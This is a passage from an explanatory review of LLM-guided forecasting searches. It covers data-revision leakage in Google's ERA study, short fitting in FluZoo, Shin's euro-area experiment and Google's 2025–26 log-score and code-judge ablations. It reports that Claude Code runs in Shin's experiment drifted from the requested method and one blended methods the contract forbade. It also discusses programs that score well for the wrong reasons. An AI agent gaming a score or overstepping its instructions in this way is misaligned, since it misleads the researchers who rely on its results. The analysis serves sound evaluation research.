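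Bracher and Funk go further and attribute "virtually the entire performance gain" to the leak. The percentages alone do not quite support that, since a 7% lead remains without the bottom row, and the lead is 8% even for revisions of 1% to 5%. Their second sort, by number of admissions, is stronger evidence. The relative WIS is 1.01 where the revision was at most one admission and 0.81 where it was more than 25. Across the 61% of state-weeks with revisions of up to ten admissions, Google Retrospective's lead is only 2%.

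The first sort puts many small states in the bottom row, because a few late reports can be a large percentage of a small state's count, while the second puts large states there. Both sorts show no lead where the revisions were negligible and the biggest lead where they were largest, so state size is unlikely to explain the pattern. Both use only the latest count, though. Earlier weeks may have changed too, so some of the remaining lead in the middle rows could still come from corrected data.

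Running the 14 programs again on the data available on each forecast date would settle the question. Bracher and Funk instead sorted existing forecasts. Heavily revised weeks may also be hard to forecast for some other reason, and ERA's programs may handle them better. But this seems unlikely, because the ensemble's errors in the nine extreme cases closely follow the provisional counts. The most reasonable reading is that Google Retrospective roughly matched the ensemble. Bracher and Funk call that impressive in itself, and they do not dismiss ERA, whose successor did well in real time the following season.

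### The claim that the gain was no artifact

In the supplement to the ERA paper, Aygün and colleagues seem to rule all this out. They write in the caption to a set of forecast plots that the gains come from better prediction "rather than statistical artifacts or a bias toward low-constant values."

That sentence is confident because the caption responds to a worry the domain expert raised in the *Peer Review File* about low, constant forecasts. The referee did not ask which version of the data the programs had used, and the plots were not designed to show it.

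The plots do contain hints, however, because they draw each forecast over the final counts. Bracher and Funk noticed that in Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly fail to line up with the counts just before them. A sensible forecast made from a provisional count looks like this once the corrected count replaces it, but someone who doesn't know about revisions would see poor forecasting.

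### What carries over to the April programs

The re-analysis covers only Google Retrospective, not the fourteen programs that beat the ensemble on the three test dates in April 2025. Those programs also used corrected admissions data, so they had the same kind of advantage over the ensemble, but the size of that advantage in those weeks is unknown.

The advantage from revised data may have been smaller in this test, because the three dates are far from the December holidays. Google Retrospective had the same data and still lost to the ensemble in April, so the corrected counts did not guarantee a win. But even the best hybrid was only 9.5% ahead of the ensemble, so a modest advantage could matter. Until somebody repeats the test with the original data, we can say that fourteen programs beat the ensemble in this test, but not that they would do so in real forecasting. The same caution applies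 to the six re-created models that did better than the hub teams' own submissions.

Comparisons among ERA's programs are safer because they all had the same input, but even these may be slightly skewed. A program that relies heavily on the latest count scores better on corrected data. In real time, that count is provisional, and a good program should discount it somewhat. A search that uses only corrected data doesn't select for code that makes this adjustment.

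The supplement's table of dates points to a further leak, which Bracher and Funk do not discuss. The searches for the April programs scored candidates' forecasts for dates up to March 29. A forecast for March 29 also covers the following three weeks, so its score depends on admissions up to April 19. If the searches scored all four horizons on every date, as the table indicates, then six of the 24 combinations of date and horizon behind each score had outcomes in the weeks of April 5 to 19. The programs then had to forecast those same weeks in the test. They did not receive the outcomes as input, but the search had picked them partly for forecasting those outcomes well. The dates for Google Retrospective overlap in the same way. It had no lead where revisions were negligible, which suggests that the effect was small over the season, though it could differ for the April programs.

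### FluZoo: sixty steps of fitting

All the programs in FluZoo forecast from the same data, so revisions could not have favored one over another in this way. The fault was in how the search computed its score. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) reports the experiment as a cautionary case alongside more successful ones.

Lucas Sheneman, of the University of Idaho, built an interpreter for the programming language Scheme that lets gradient descent fit the numerical constants in any program the interpreter runs. This allows a search with two loops. In the outer loop, a language model proposes the structure of a program, for example which groups of people an epidemic model distinguishes and how infection moves between regions. In the inner loop, an optimizer fits the constants in that structure, such as the transmission rate. The outer loop then scores the fitted program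 and selects what to build on.

The FluZoo programs forecast the share of outpatient visits that are for influenza-like illness, nationally and in ten US regions, one to four weeks ahead. Sheneman fitted them to seasons from 2010 to 2017, used three later seasons for validation (the search sample), and kept the 2023–24 season as a holdout. Fitting takes time, so the search ran only 60 steps of Adam on each candidate. Adam is a standard optimizer that adjusts all the constants slightly at each step to improve the fit.

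Sheneman ran three searches of 200 iterations each. The best model overall had 11 parameters. It linked the regions through their average level of infection and calculated reported illness from both infectious people and those infected but not yet infectious. Its validation RMSE was 0.0100, an error of about one percentage point. It appeared to beat a hand-written regional version of the textbook SEIR model, which moves people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered.

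Sheneman then scored the winner again under a stricter procedure with 300 steps, and did the same for the SEIR model and a variant, SEIRS, in which recovered people can become susceptible again:

| Program | Validation RMSE | Holdout RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the search, 11 parameters | 0.01477 | 0.01812 |
| Hand-written regional SEIR | 0.01488 | 0.01805 |
| Hand-written SEIRS | 0.01473 | 0.01856 |

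The winner no longer had a clear advantage over the SEIR model. Its error was 0.7% lower on the validation seasons and 0.4% higher on the holdout season. With only one holdout season, differences this small don't show which model is more accurate.

### Why short fitting can favor a flexible program

Sheneman's explanation is that stopping after 60 steps acted as an implicit regularizer, meaning something that keeps a model from fitting the noise in its data. A simplified case shows how. Suppose the fitting error is shaped like a bowl, and plain gradient descent moves toward the bottom with step size $\eta$. In a direction where the bowl has curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $t$ steps, the parameter has therefore covered this share of the way from its starting value to its best-fitting value:

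$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

The curvature is low for a parameter that the data barely determine and high for one that they determine well, because even a small change in the latter makes the fit much worse. A well-determined parameter with $\eta\lambda = 0.05$ covers 95% of the distance in 60 steps, while a barely determined one with $\eta\lambda = 0.002$ covers 11% in 60 steps and 45% in 300. The numbers would differ with Adam, which adjusts its steps separately for each parameter, but a short run can still leave some parameters close to where they started.

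A program with 11 parameters is likely to have several that a few influenza seasons barely determine. After 60 steps of fitting, these parameters have not had much chance to overfit the training seasons, so the program benefits from its extra structure with little overfitting. Longer fitting increases the overfitting and harms the program's forecasts more than it would harm a simpler model's.

The starting values may also matter, though Sheneman does not test this. The language model chooses an initial value for every parameter when it writes a FluZoo program. If the optimizer barely changes some of these values, the outer search is in effect selecting them by validation score, when the inner loop was supposed to fit them to the training seasons.

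It is also unclear how much of the change came from the number of steps, because the stricter procedure also made forecasts from a series of dates within each season and refitted the starting state of the epidemic before each one. The winner's two scores, 0.0100 and then 0.01477, therefore come from different tests. Scoring both programs at 60 and 300 steps, with everything else fixed, would isolate the effect of fitting. Some of the winner's lead was probably luck, since it was the best of hundreds of candidates on three validation seasons.

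Stopping at 60 steps would be reasonable if the program's advantage held up on the holdout, but Sheneman gives no holdout score for the 60-step version. Even if the advantage did hold up, it would be partly due to the early stopping, and the SEIR model might benefit from tuning the number of steps too. The search mixed the effect of the epidemic structure with the effect of how it was fitted, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know which structure forecasts best.

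### Checking the score before interpreting the win

Growth figures change after publication, so economists have long kept dated snapshots of the data, called vintages. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) cites the real-time data set that Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built for US macroeconomic forecasting. A retrospective test should give the program, on each forecast date, only the vintage that existed on that date. The same rule has to apply during the search as well as the final test, or the search will select programs for a kind of data they will never get in use. Epidemic data has archives of past snapshots too, and Bracher and Funk mention a new tool, EpiBenchmark, that retrieves and freezes them.

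Their first recommendation, to submit forecasts before the outcomes are known, is simpler. It rules out even leaks that nobody has thought of, and later information can get in in many ways. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined a language model that answered forecasting questions using web pages filtered to predate a cutoff, some of which still contained later information. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. With clean pages, the model scored 0.24, no better than without any pages. With pages that strongly gave away the answer, it scored 0.108, which would look like real forecasting skill to someone who saw only that number.

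When a live test would take too long and the old snapshots are incomplete, evaluators can instead sort the results by size of revision, which requires only the first and final value of each count. If a method's lead disappears where the two values agree, the lead may have come from revised data.

A researcher can check for unfinished fitting by fitting the winner and its rivals for longer, under one procedure, and seeing whether the ranking holds. The winner in another of Sheneman's experiments passed this check. The search was for a formula describing how batteries lose capacity, and it used artificial data from a known formula with a sharp bend. It started from a smooth curve that cannot bend this way, and two of its three runs found the family of formulas that had generated the data. After 300 steps, the recovered program's error on later battery cycles was 0.0111, compared with 0.0301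 for the smooth curve. This result is much more convincing than the influenza one because the gap is large and Sheneman could compare the recovered structure with the right answer.

A hand-written program from the correct family had an error of 0.0143, 29% higher than the recovered program's, although the two can express the same curves. The gap presumably comes from how the parameters are written or where the fitting starts. So fitting still influenced the scores even after 300 steps, and a difference of that size between two rival structures would be weak evidence for the better-scoring one.

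Sheneman recommends fitting fully during the search or, to save computation, ranking the leading candidates again after a full fit. Giving 600 candidates 60 steps each takes 36,000 steps, and giving the best 20 a further 300 steps each adds 6,000. Fitting all 600 for 300 steps would take 180,000. Re-ranking can lower a program that ranked too high because of short fitting, but it cannot recover a good one that the search discarded because 60 steps were too few to fit it. Sheneman also suggests scoring on several different splits of the data, penalizing extra parameters, and favoring structures that recur across separate searches.

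## Euro-area growth: a search told to tune one method turns to others

Shin ran the same search for an economic forecasting method three separate times, which makes it possible to look for structures that recur across searches, as Sheneman suggests. In each run, a language model received the same instructions, data and starting script, and had to find a way of tuning a method called peLASSO. The runs ended with three different methods, two of them far from peLASSO and the third a mix of peLASSO and something else.

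Shin published the experiment as a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper in August 2026. Unlike the COVID-19 study, it provides both a log of the code changes and scores for several intermediate programs as well as the winners. Those scores help to show what produced the gains.

### Why a plain average is hard to beat

The task is forecast combination. Every quarter the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters how fast the euro-area economy will grow, and an analyst wants to merge their answers into one forecast. The obvious way is to average them. In theory the analyst can do better by giving more weight to forecasters with smaller errors. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, give the case of two unbiased forecasters whose errors are unrelated. The best weight on the first is

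$$\beta^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their errors. If the second forecaster's errors are 20% larger, the best weight on the first is 0.59. But the resulting RMSE is only 1.6% lower than that of the plain average, and the analyst has to estimate the weight from past errors. An estimate above 0.68 or below 0.50 already does worse than averaging.

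Combining more forecasters means estimating more weights, each of which can be wrong. Diebold and Shin combine 23 forecasters using at most 20 quarters of history, so an ordinary regression has more weights than observations and no unique solution.

Economists call the success of the simple average the forecast combination puzzle. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many alternatives on the same survey and found that only a few beat the simple average for GDP growth. Researchers still propose solutions, as Lee and Lee (2025) do in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*.

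### How peLASSO works

The name stands for partially egalitarian LASSO. Francis Diebold, of the University of Pennsylvania, and Shin designed the two-step method to drop most forecasters and treat the rest nearly equally.

The first step uses LASSO, a standard regression method that sets some weights to exactly zero. If $y_t$ is growth in period $t$ and $f_{it}$ is forecaster $i$'s prediction of it, LASSO picks the weights $\beta_i$ that minimize

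$$\sum_{t}\Big(y_t-\sum_{i}\beta_i f_{it}\Big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_{i}|\beta_i|$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes the size of the weights, and a larger $\lambda_1$ leaves fewer forecasters with a nonzero weight.

Suppose $k$ forecasters survive. The second step estimates their weights again, this time with a penalty for differing from $1/k$:

$$\sum_{t}\Big(y_t-\sum_{i}\beta_i f_{it}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{i}\Big(\beta_i-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^2$$

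With $\lambda_2=0$, the weights depend only on the past data. With a very large $\lambda_2$, every survivor gets the weight $1/k$, so the result is a plain average of the survivors.

$\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are difficult to choose. Diebold and Shin tried a grid of 200 values and reported results for those with the lowest RMSE over the whole test period. With these values, peLASSO kept about three forecasters on average and weighted them equally. Its RMSE was 1.40 percentage points, against 1.50 for the simple average of all 23. No real forecaster could have chosen the values with this hindsight, and Diebold and Shin offered no rule for choosing them from past data. They turned instead to simpler methods that average a few recently successful forecasters. Shin's 2026 experiment gave the unsolved tuning problem to the language model.

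### Instructions that pull in two directions

The written instructions, which Shin calls the contract, run to about 835 words. The goal is to find the best way of choosing the λ values from past data, and the contract limits the search to the two-step method: "Do not try to combine with other methods." Near the end, the contract includes advice for when the language model runs out of ideas, such as "try combining previous near-misses, or try more radical approaches."

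A model can follow both. A near-miss could be another rule for choosing λ, and a radical approach could be an unusual one. But a model that has already tried the usual tuning rules has some reason to read the advice as permission for larger changes, a tension Shin points out. Some of the departures may therefore come partly from the contract as well as the score, and separating the two would take further runs without the advice.

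The contract also lists the RMSE of the simple average (about 1.50) and of peLASSO with hindsight (about 1.40), gives 1.42 to 1.48 as a realistic range, and sets closing the gap as the model's target. The loop continues until the budget runs out, even if the model closes the gap early.

The programming interface leaves even more room to depart from peLASSO. The script has to define a function named `select_lambda`, but the function returns a finished forecast and a label for the method, and it doesn't have to return or use a λ. If it had returned only the two λ values and the evaluator had computed the forecast from them, the searches could not have switched to other methods.

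### Which rules can code check?

Shin calls a restriction machine-checkable if a program can detect violations without anyone's judgment. Most of the main rules in the contract meet this standard:

| Rule | How Shin can check it |
|---|---|
| For row $t$ of the data, use outcomes only up to row $t-1$ | The evaluator passes only those outcomes to the script |
| Edit only the forecasting script | The version history shows every edited file |
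| Finish each run within 30 minutes | The run log shows the time |
| Stop after about 200 experiments | The log has one row per experiment |
| Do not combine peLASSO with other methods | Someone has to read the code |

Only the first rule is built into the evaluator. A researcher can check the others in the middle of the table afterwards from the traces they leave. The runs went slightly over the experiment budget, taking 232, 228 and 201 experiments.

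Because the last rule has no automatic check, Shin distinguishes two sets of programs. The effective admissible set contains every program that satisfies the machine-checkable rules. The researcher's semantic intent is the smaller set the researcher had in mind when writing the contract. Shin defines drift as a search path that stays inside the first set but leaves the second.

In an ordinary specification search, a researcher lists, say, twelve possible regressions and the computer tries each one, so the search cannot drift to other methods. The new loops are more powerful because they are not limited to a list. According to Fortune, Andrej Karpathy dismissed an older automated technique for designing neural networks as far weaker than his autoresearch, which has "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code." That freedom was a drawback for Shin's question, since a good forecast from another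 method does not solve the problem of tuning the requested one.

### Run 1: weights that are far from equal

All three runs used Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model and started from the simple average. Of the 661 experiments, 149 improved on the best score so far, 504 did not, and eight crashed. The early attempts stayed close to the request and chose λ by cross-validation. Cross-validation hides part of the past data, fits the model to the rest with each candidate λ, and picks a value for which the model predicts the hidden part well.

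An early program from Run 1, which Shin labels Run 1b, does just this. It selects forecasters by LASSO with a cross-validated λ and averages the survivors. Shin calls it the closest variant to the original method. The next phase replaced LASSO with the elastic net, a related penalty, and the average with a median. The final program goes further:

1. It fits an elastic net and chooses a λ by cross-validation.
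2. It looks at the fits for many λ values near that one and counts how often each forecaster has a nonzero weight. This is called stability selection. Forecasters with a frequency $\pi_k$ above 40% survive.
3. It gives each survivor the weight $w_k=\pi_k^2/\text{RMSE}_k^{14}$, where $\text{RMSE}_k$ measures the forecaster's errors in the last two rows of the data.
4. If the largest weight is more than five times the second largest, it uses that forecaster alone. Otherwise it sorts the survivors' forecasts and takes the point 44% of the way up, counting by weight.

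The exponent of 14 makes the weights extremely sensitive to recent luck. If two forecasters are equally stable and one has an RMSE 11% lower over those two quarters, its weight is more than five times the other's. If these two rank first and second, the program drops every forecaster but the leader. The second step of peLASSO was meant to pull the surviving forecasters toward equal weights, which is nearly the opposite.

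The contract asked for a method free of tuning. This one contains at least eight hand-set numbers, including the power of 14, which the search picked after trying values from 2 to 20. The search scored each candidate on the entire search sample, so the chosen numbers depend on outcomes from the whole period, as Diebold and Shin's λ penalties did. Because the method also uses hindsight, beating the hindsight benchmark on the search sample is less impressive than it sounds.

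### Run 2: no LASSO at all

Run 2 abandoned peLASSO completely, so its final program has no λ to choose. The program ranks the forecasters by their past errors, weighting the newest error about 400 times as heavily as the oldest. It uses cross-validation to decide how many of the top forecasters to keep (3 to 18) and how much history to use, then takes the median of their forecasts.

Up to this point, the program resembles the methods that Diebold and Shin proposed as simpler alternatives to peLASSO. Both drop the forecasters with poor recent records and treat the rest about equally. The last step is new:

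$$\hat y_t=\tilde y_t-0.8\,(\hat y_{t-1}-y_{t-1})$$

Here $\tilde y_t$ is the median forecast and the bracket is the error in the previous row, which the program calculates with a slightly different selection of forecasters. If the median forecast is 2.0% and the previous one was half a point too high, the program forecasts 1.6%. Shin calls this a bias correction. It could be applied to the output of any forecasting method, and it does not select or weight forecasters.

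### Run 3: the request with an addition

Run 3 stayed closest to the request, and Shin prints part of its log. Seven of the 201 experiments show how it went:

| Experiment | Program | RMSE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple average | 1.504 | Keep |
| 2 | peLASSO with a cross-validated λ | 1.469 | Keep |
| 4 | peLASSO with both λ values chosen by cross-validation | 1.956 | Discard |
| 45 | Adaptive LASSO in the first step, average in the second | 1.384 | Keep |
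| 113 | Same approach, averaging over several good λ values | 1.320 | Keep |
| 138 | 80% of the above, 20% egalitarian ridge regression | 1.253 | Keep |
| 201 | 70% peLASSO variant, 30% egalitarian elastic net | 1.216 | Keep |

Experiment 4 attempted the original problem directly, with two penalties to choose, and did much worse than the simple average. The later programs dropped the second penalty and just averaged the remaining forecasts. This simplification is reasonable because Diebold and Shin had found with hindsight that the second penalty should be very large.

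Adaptive LASSO penalizes a forecaster more heavily if a preliminary regression gave it a small weight. Diebold and Shin had tested it as a version of their first step, so experiment 45 is still a fair answer to the request. Experiment 45 also beat the hindsight benchmark of 1.40. If the loop had stopped once it closed the gap, Run 3 would have ended with a recognizable form of peLASSO.

Instead, the search ran for another 156 experiments, and by experiment 138 it was combining peLASSO with another method, which the contract forbids. The added method starts with a weight of 1/23 for every forecaster and adjusts from there, so it can bring back forecasters that the first step removed. It contributes 30% of the final forecast.

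### Scores on the later years

Shin collected the holdout data, which cover the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches ended. The researcher should score the chosen program on these data only once, since revising it after seeing the score would make the holdout part of the search. Keeping the data out of the folder is not quite enough, because a coding assistant with internet access could download them. The language model's training data may also cover these years, including the collapse in growth in 2020. Shin therefore treats the holdout as a guardrail rather than proof.

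The table shows each program's RMSE divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means the program was more accurate than the simple average. Run 2a is Run 2 without the bias correction, and Run 3a is an earlier program from Run 3 that uses adaptive LASSO and a plain average.

| Program | Search sample | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| peLASSO, best fixed λ for each period | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
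| Run 1b, closest to the request | 0.964 | 1.027 | 1.134 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2a | 0.869 | 0.990 | 0.976 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3a | 0.870 | 1.005 | 1.106 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

The experiment did not find a rule for tuning peLASSO that works. Run 1b did 2.7% worse than the simple average on the holdout, and Run 3a did no better than the average either. Run 2 beat the average by 19% on new data, but it contains no peLASSO, so someone who saw only the final scores might wrongly credit the gain to tuning peLASSO.

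Even the best fixed λ for the holdout, chosen with hindsight, would have lowered the RMSE by only 0.5%. A rule that changes λ over time can beat any fixed value, but this result makes a large gain from better tuning less likely.

Run 2 and Run 2a provide the cleanest test in the paper because they differ only in the bias correction. Without it, the holdout gain falls from 18.9% to 1.0%, so the ranking and the choice of history contributed very little on their own. Shin does not report the obvious next test, which is to add the same correction to the simple average and to peLASSO. If both improved by a similar amount, there would be no reason to prefer Run 2's way of choosing forecasters.

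The comparisons for the other two runs are less precise. Run 1 beats its two earlier versions on the holdout, but both lack stability selection and the performance weights, so the effects of these two components can't be separated. In Run 3, the program scored 1.020 on the holdout without the blend and 1.089 with it, but the two versions also differ in a few smaller settings.

### How much can 36 quarters show?

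Shin tested each program against the simple average with the Diebold–Mariano test, which measures the difference in squared errors relative to how much it varies from quarter to quarter. The one-sided p-values on the holdout are 0.177 for Run 1, 0.127 for Run 2 and 0.852 for Run 3. If Run 2 were no more accurate than the average, a lead at least this large would appear about one time in eight. Shin warns that the tests have little power because the sample is small and errors in neighboring quarters resemble each other. A real improvement could easily fail to reach the usual 5% threshold.

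The full holdout also depends heavily on the pandemic. Leaving out 2020 lowers the RMSE of the simple average from 2.979 to 1.120, so those four quarters account for about 87% of its total squared error. The last column of the table is therefore more informative about ordinary years. Run 2 still leads there, with a p-value of 0.108.

Run 3's apparent failure is also uncertain. Shin repeated the evaluation with a newly built data set, using the growth figures available in 2026 and filling in missing forecasts again. Run 3's relative RMSE on the holdout changed from 1.089 to 0.962. In the March version of the paper, Shin interpreted this as a sign that the program was sensitive to the data version. In the August version, Shin described the change as not meaningful because the p-values were high in both cases. This evidence doesn't show whether Run 3 is better or worse than averaging.

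The same exercise gives a clearer reason for caution about the search sample. The growth figures for those years had changed by only 0.08 percentage points on average, yet Run 3a's relative RMSE rose from 0.870 to 0.987, and that of the later version without the blend rose from 0.869 to 0.995. This small change in the data erased nearly all the improvement from over a hundred experiments. The much simpler Run 1b stayed at 0.964.

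### The previous error was not yet known

Run 2's lead depends on the previous row's error, so it matters whether anyone could have known that error when the forecast was made. According to Diebold and Shin, forecasters in the survey predict growth one year beyond the latest published figure. In the first quarter of 2007, for example, that figure was for the third quarter of 2006, so they predicted growth over the year to the third quarter of 2007.

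The previous row contains the forecast for the year to the second quarter of 2007. That quarter ended in June, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, needs about a month to produce even a preliminary figure. The error that Run 2 uses for its correction therefore did not exist yet in early 2007.

Run 2 broke no rule by using it. The evaluator allows outcomes up to row $t-1$, a design taken from the original study. Diebold and Shin set the weights for the fourth quarter of 2000 using outcomes up to the third quarter, although the fourth-quarter forecasts came from a survey in the second quarter. The outcomes were also revised figures from 2018. The contract calls the rule "no lookahead," but the code enforces only the order of the rows and does not check whether people knew a figure on a given date.

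An analyst could still use Run 2 by waiting for the missing figure. By then, the quarter to be forecast would have begun, and the task would be easier than the one the survey respondents faced.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Growth over a year is roughly the sum of growth in four quarters. Suppose that each quarter brings an unpredictable surprise of the same typical size. The error for the year to the third quarter of 2007 is then the sum of four surprises, and the error in the previous row contains three of the same ones. The best correction multiplies the previous error by 3/4 and reduces the RMSE to

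$$\sqrt{1-(3/4)^2}\approx 0.66$$

of its former value. The search arrived at a multiplier of 0.8. Adding the correction reduced Run 2's RMSE to 0.59 of its former value on the search sample and 0.82 on the holdout (0.76 without 2020). Overlapping years could therefore explain a gain of about this size without any skill at forecasting.

The newest error an analyst could have known in early 2007 was for the year to the third quarter of 2006, which shares no quarter with the target. In the simplified case, correcting for that error would gain nothing. Real forecasters can be too optimistic for years at a time, so some of the gain might remain. Rerunning the program without the three most recent outcomes would show how much remains, but neither version of Shin's paper includes this test.

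Shin attributes the correction's success to a structural feature of the errors, and in the March version identifies it as serial correlation, meaning that each error resembles the one before. This fits the overlap explanation well. The years overlap in the holdout as they do in the search sample, so a good holdout score does not show whether the correction is useful or arrives too late to use.

The other programs had the same early access to outcomes. Run 1 bases its performance weights on the last two rows, neither of which was complete at the time of the survey. Only the simple average uses no past outcomes, so the other methods' advantage over it may be overstated. The negative result for peLASSO is more reliable, because Run 1b also had the extra information and still did worse than the simple average on the holdout.

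## Respiratory viruses in 2025–26: a different score and an automated judge

During the 2025–26 season, the one after the COVID-19 study, Google's epidemic forecasters used a revised ERA-type system to forecast hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Each forecast was due before the outcome existed, so the programs could not use the outcome to make it. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and two retrospective experiments on programs that score well for the wrong reasons. One experiment concerned the choice of score, and the other concerned an automated judge, a language model that reads generated code and rates how closely it follows the requested method.

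### Forecasts submitted before the outcomes

The system wrote a range of programs and combined their forecasts into an ensemble, whereas each search behind Google Retrospective had produced a single best program. The team submitted its forecasts to the hubs as other teams did, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google_SAI-FluEns among the contributing models. According to Google Research (2026), the influenza forecasts began when FluSight opened in November and covered every state up to four weeks ahead. The team joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs late in 2025.

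Martinson and colleagues report that their ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the hub ensembles. Bracher and Funk, who had traced Google Retrospective's lead to revised data, call the real-time performance convincing and note that the new system topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. Their assessment is more credible because they criticized the earlier study, but they cite the Google paper and report no scoring of their own.

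The outside evidence is best for influenza. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 39 models that submitted at least 75% of the forecasts, and the hub ensemble ranked seventh. In *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, Shamsi (2026) writes that the CDC announced Google's model as the best. If so, five other models also beat the hub ensemble, so ranking first is more impressive than beating the ensemble. The season was also difficult to forecast, and the hub ensemble's 95% intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Google was new to the challenge, while *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that teams that had participated for more years tended to forecast more accurately.

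The evidence for RSV is weaker. In April, Google Research wrote that it had relied on internal analyses because RSV had no public leaderboard. Three weeks later, Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, reported the best season-averaged accuracy for all three viruses, but this is also a Google publication. The RSV hub was new, and CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* cautions that single models can outperform an ensemble, especially one that combines few models. The RSV hub's ensemble may therefore have been easier to beat than the influenza hub's.

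These results don't support the claim about 2024–25. Bracher and Funk point out that the team had substantially revised the method and that relative performance can change a lot over time. The live results do show that this kind of system can produce excellent forecasts without information from the future, but they don't show which methods its programs implement.

### Two experiments in one sentence

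Martinson and colleagues also claim that their system translates epidemiological theory into accurate code. Their evidence that the code follows the theory comes from two retrospective experiments, not from the live season. Both are ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and see what changes. According to the abstract, the experiments show that optimizing log-scale distance metrics prevents reward hacking and that a judge in the loop "ensures structural fidelity to complex scientific theories."

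That sentence does not explain what the programs did to gain score, what material the judge received or how its verdict entered the search. It also omits how the team measured fidelity and how much the judge reduced accuracy. The abstract does not make clear whether the judge screened the programs in the live ensemble. Without numbers, it is hard to know how much confidence to place in strong words like "prevents" and "ensures". But one can still work out what a new score and a judge can fix.

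### Which errors count

A log-scale score compares the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, so it measures errors as ratios. The numerical example below illustrates this and is not the paper's account of the hack.

Say that 1,000 patients enter hospitals in a large state and 20 in a small one, and that a program forecasts 1,100 and 30. On the natural scale the errors are 100 and 10, so the large state counts ten times as much. On the log scale they are

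$$\ln\frac{1100}{1000}\approx 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{30}{20}\approx 0.41$$

and the small state counts about four times as much. This can change which program a search keeps:

| Program | Forecast for the large state | Forecast for the small state | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,050 | 30 | 30 | 0.23 |
| B | 1,100 | 22 | 51 | 0.10 |

A greedy loop that uses the natural scale keeps A. With the log scale it keeps B, which is 10% too high in both states.

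On the natural scale, better forecasts for small states barely improve a program's score. If a program's error is 100 in a large state and 10 in a small one, reducing the large state's error to 90 improves the score as much as forecasting the small state perfectly. A search can therefore keep a program that is useless in most of the country if it does well in a few populous states around the peak. Scoring on the log scale removes most of this bias toward populous states and the peak.

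The log score introduces a different problem, though. Evaluators usually add 1 to every count first, because zero has no logarithm. A forecast of 1 when 3 patients arrive has a log error of 0.69, slightly more than a forecast of 1,900 when 1,000 arrive. A search could therefore improve this score by fitting noise in the smallest states during quiet weeks. Which score is better depends on the purpose of the forecasts. A state health department cares about its own percentage error, while a national agency allocating beds or drugs may care more about the total number of patients.

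The public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19 already rank teams by the WIS of log-transformed values, according to Google Research. Optimizing a search for the same score is legitimate, but it could account for some of a program's lead over teams that tuned their models on the natural scale. A relative WIS from these leaderboards is also not directly comparable with the 11% gain in the 2024–25 study, which used the natural scale.

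### What a new scale cannot fix

On the log scale, the penalty for the quantile at level $\tau$ becomes

$$2\,\{\mathbf{1}(y \le q_\tau)-\tau\}\,(\ln q_\tau-\ln y)$$

The part in braces is the same as before, because taking logarithms does not change which of two numbers is larger. The rate at which the expected penalty changes is divided by $q_\tau$, so the penalty is lowest at the same quantile as on the natural scale. The score is still proper, so a forecaster with settled beliefs should report the same 23 numbers under either version. The scale matters for imperfect programs because it determines which of their mistakes receive the largest penalties.

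In the earlier example, the tree program beat the requested epidemic simulation with a WIS of 20.3 against 23.3. It also won on the log scale, with 0.171 against 0.194.

A log scale can stop a program from benefiting from a particular pattern of errors. But if the program replaces the requested method with one that forecasts better, changing the scale will reverse the ranking only by luck. To select for the requested method, the search must use information about the code.

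### How a verdict can enter the search

A judge that reads code can supply this information, and a designer can use its verdict in several ways. Martinson and colleagues do not specify in their abstract how they used the verdict, so the following are general possibilities.

The firmest is a veto. The search discards every program with a rating below some minimum and picks the most accurate of the rest. A softer option is to add a penalty to the score. If $J$ is the judge's rating from 0 to 1, the search minimizes

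$$\text{WIS}+\lambda\,(1-J)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of a departure. Suppose the judge gives the simulation 0.9 and the tree program 0.2. On the natural scale, the simulation wins only if $\lambda$ is above 4.3. On the log scale, anything above about 0.03 is enough. A designer who changes the scale therefore has to set $\lambda$ again. With a penalty, a program can also buy its way out of the requested method if its forecasts are accurate enough.

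The weakest option is to add the judge's comments to the next prompt as advice, while accuracy alone decides which programs are kept. Ordinary instructions already work this way. *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Sierra Nevada Watersheds with Agentic AI* (2026) used ERA to improve river forecasts, and the language model received the current score, execution logs and the users' instructions each time it modified a program.

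### What adherence costs

A veto can only shrink the set of eligible programs, so it cannot improve the best score available on the search sample. But a search tries only a small part of that set, and good guidance might lead it to better programs than it would otherwise find. A veto that worsens the search score can also improve results on new data. In Shin's third run, the blend that the contract prohibited improved the search score but was accompanied by a worse result on the holdout. A judge that rejected the blend would have reduced accuracy during the search, but perhaps not afterwards.

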